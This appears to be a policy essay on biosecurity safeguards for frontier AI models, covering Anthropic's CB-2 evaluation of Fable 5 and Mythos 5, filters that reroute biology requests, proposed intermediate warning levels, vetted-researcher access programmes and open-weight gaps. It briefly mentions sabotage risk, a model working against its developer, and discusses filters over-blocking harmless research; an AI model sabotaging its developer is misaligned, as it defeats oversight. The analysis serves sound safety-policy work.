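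### What Anthropic did in June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (9 June 2026) that the model did not reach CB-2, the company's threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. But Anthropic judged the model to be close to the threshold, and thought it might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

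The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless research task. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. There were only six teams and all of them used the model, so the generalists may have just been better at this task. Still, the task was close to a research proxy, and the result suggested danger.

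However, the model rarely came up with approaches that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans with flaws it had already identified. In a separate trial, five teams used it to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic added protections anyway:

- *Broader filters.* Fable 5's block on most biology requests also covered chemistry, whereas Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. At launch, blocked requests in Anthropic's apps went to Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice. For developers using the model through their own software, a blocked request failed unless they had arranged a fallback.
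- *Verified access.* Anthropic planned to let a small number of vetted researchers use the model without its biology and chemistry filters.
- *Record-keeping.* Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. This was to help it detect attacks spread over many requests, and it applied to every kind of misuse.

Anthropic aimed the first two at novel biological and chemical weapons. It kept its existing security for the model's weights, although it thought a sophisticated state group making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the unfiltered model. Filters do nothing against a group that has stolen the weights, and Anthropic said it was still developing protections against sophisticated state groups. It had restricted researchers before it could strongly protect the weights against theft, probably because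 filters are much quicker to build.

It is also unclear how much the filters achieve. By August, Fable 5 was sending blocked requests to Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic (2026), Opus 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests related to novel weapons, and slightly better on some, though other evidence suggests that Mythos 5 is stronger. If the automated tests are the better guide, sending a request to Opus 5 gives little protection and barely hinders honest researchers. Both effects are larger if the other evidence is more accurate.

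By October, Anthropic was using the broader filters on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and narrower ones on Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It treated all six as having CB-1 capabilities and none as having CB-2. In practice, it had created a level between CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's summaries compare the models with one another but don't give a test result that would move a model from one set of filters to the other.

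### The case for intermediate levels

That June, one critic argued that a threshold defined by a finished weapon biases developers towards finding that a model hasn't crossed it, even if everyone involved is honest. Assessors need only one missing or uncertain step to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, but to conclude that it has, they need evidence that it can help with the whole route from design to deployment, which they can't ethically test.

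The critic would keep the final thresholds and add warning levels below them. Each warning level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how much time the model saves in a trial or how often people have to correct it. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level and would have to justify not acting.

To see how large the bias could be, suppose making a weapon takes six steps and assessors have a separate test for each. Each test has a 90% chance of detecting real help and a 10% chance of a false positive, and the errors are independent.

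| Tests that must be positive | Chance of flagging a model that helps with all six steps | Chance of flagging a model that helps with none |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 53% | 0.0001% |
| At least four | 98% | 0.1% |
| Any one | Almost 100% | 47% |

An alarm that requires a model to pass all six tests misses a dangerous model almost half the time, even though each test is good. Requiring four works much better. Real tests would do worse, because a model that needs better prompting may fail several of them at once. The table also leaves out the hardest case, a model that helps with only five of the six steps. That model is dangerous if the group using it can manage the sixth step alone, and much less dangerous otherwise.

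For an unspecified threat, nobody can list the six steps, so intermediate levels would have to use the bottlenecks that many weapons share.

Anthropic already does part of what the proposal calls for. For its test of RNA sequence design, it set two thresholds in advance, at the 75th percentile of 57 human participants and at the best participant's score. Mythos 5 passed the lower one. Anthropic describes the test as an early indicator of an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. It didn't tie either threshold to a particular safeguard, as the proposal would.

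One objection to having more levels is that they produce more alarms. In the example, nearly half of the harmless models would set off a response if a single positive test were enough. That would be tolerable if the response were another test, but not if it shut biologists out. Early levels should therefore lead only to the less disruptive responses.

Another reply is that a developer may revise a commitment it made on weak evidence as soon as the commitment becomes inconvenient. Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 two weeks before it released Fable 5. A developer in that position can say the old trigger was badly designed, and will often be partly right, because the trigger was based on weak evidence.

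Some early commitments hold, at least for a while. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding it hard to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research. It promised to write a report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model might work against its developer, for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that this model did not cross the threshold. A rise in general capability triggered the report, and a report is much easier to deliver than a restriction on a product.

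A developer could also make revisions less suspect by judging the next model under both the old and the new wording. If Anthropic had done this for Mythos 5, readers would know whether the change in May affected the result.

The June case partly supports both sides. Anthropic added protections even though it had no formal intermediate level. But it did so at its own discretion, and a company under more commercial pressure could report the same finding and add no protections.

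### Access for verified researchers

A developer that blocks the public from using its AI for advanced biology can still give access to people it has checked. This works even for threats no one has specified, as customer checks at a cloud lab do.

OpenAI has several such programmes. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets vetted organisations use its main models for legitimate biology after they give details of themselves and their planned work. OpenAI's most capable biology models are in a separate series, GPT-Rosalind, which it launched in April 2026 for selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved access for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research, and have strong security and governance controls. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide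 on 11 September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

OpenAI has two other, narrower access routes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements, after a review that includes their biosafety and security controls. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes a biodefence programme in which OpenAI pays for access by selected developers and government partners. The developers work on early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines.

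Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters. Organisations can submit their details on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* page to find out whether they may be eligible. *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an article by the vendor IntuitionLabs, describes the programme as invite-only in September. OpenAI's programme for its strongest biology models therefore seems more open.

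Because these programmes mostly vet organisations, an independent scientist or a small company without formal security controls may struggle to get in. A hostile group might find it easier, since a state could place one of the expert teams that CB-2 concerns in a genuine research institute with good paperwork. Verification would probably stop amateurs more reliably than it would stop these teams, though it would at least link the teams' requests to a known organisation.

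There is little public evidence about how many researchers the filters wrongly block. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. But that figure covers all users, so if 2% of sessions were about biology, Anthropic could have rerouted all of those and still reported the same figure. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that Fable 5 rerouted "sometimes comically" broad.

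IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record which model answered each request, because an unnoticed switch to the weaker model can make an analysis hard to reproduce. Researchers who need the stronger model may lose much more. Anthropic says that its own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. These are a developer's claims about unfinished work, but they suggest what a laboratory without access might be missing.

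Developers could measure the problem by asking independent biologists to review a random sample of blocked requests. The reviewers would record how many were harmless and how often the weaker model's answer was good enough. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether a filter hinders harmless research more than the danger justifies.

### Models outside the developer's control

A developer can filter, monitor and restrict only the models it runs. Open-weight models that others have released are the largest gap in these controls, because anyone with suitable computers can run a private copy without safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies if an alarm comes later.

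If an open-weight model offers nearly the same help, a developer that blocks a request hinders honest researchers less, but it also does less to stop a weapons project, because both can use the open-weight model instead. CB-2 always compares a model with those of 2023, so Anthropic can't find a model harmless just because open-weight models have caught up, but this fixed baseline doesn't make the resulting restrictions more effective.

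Developers can do a little to slow the spread of this ability. Fable 5's filters also screen for distillation, in which someone collects many of a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic worries that others could release models trained this way without appropriate safeguards. But these filters can't stop another laboratory from developing the same ability through its own research.

Regulation could cover more developers, but not necessarily all. Under Anthropic's proposal, the rules would apply to a company only if its models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and it either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A smaller laboratory could publish a capable model and fall below both financial thresholds. Anthropic suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capability.

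The same proposal includes public defences that would help "wherever the capability originates", such as disease surveillance and stockpiles, which take years to build. If a leading company's model sets off an alarm, open-weight models may well reach the same level later, so governments could use that time to prepare. Better surveillance would also help against natural epidemics, so even a weak research signal can justify starting work on it.
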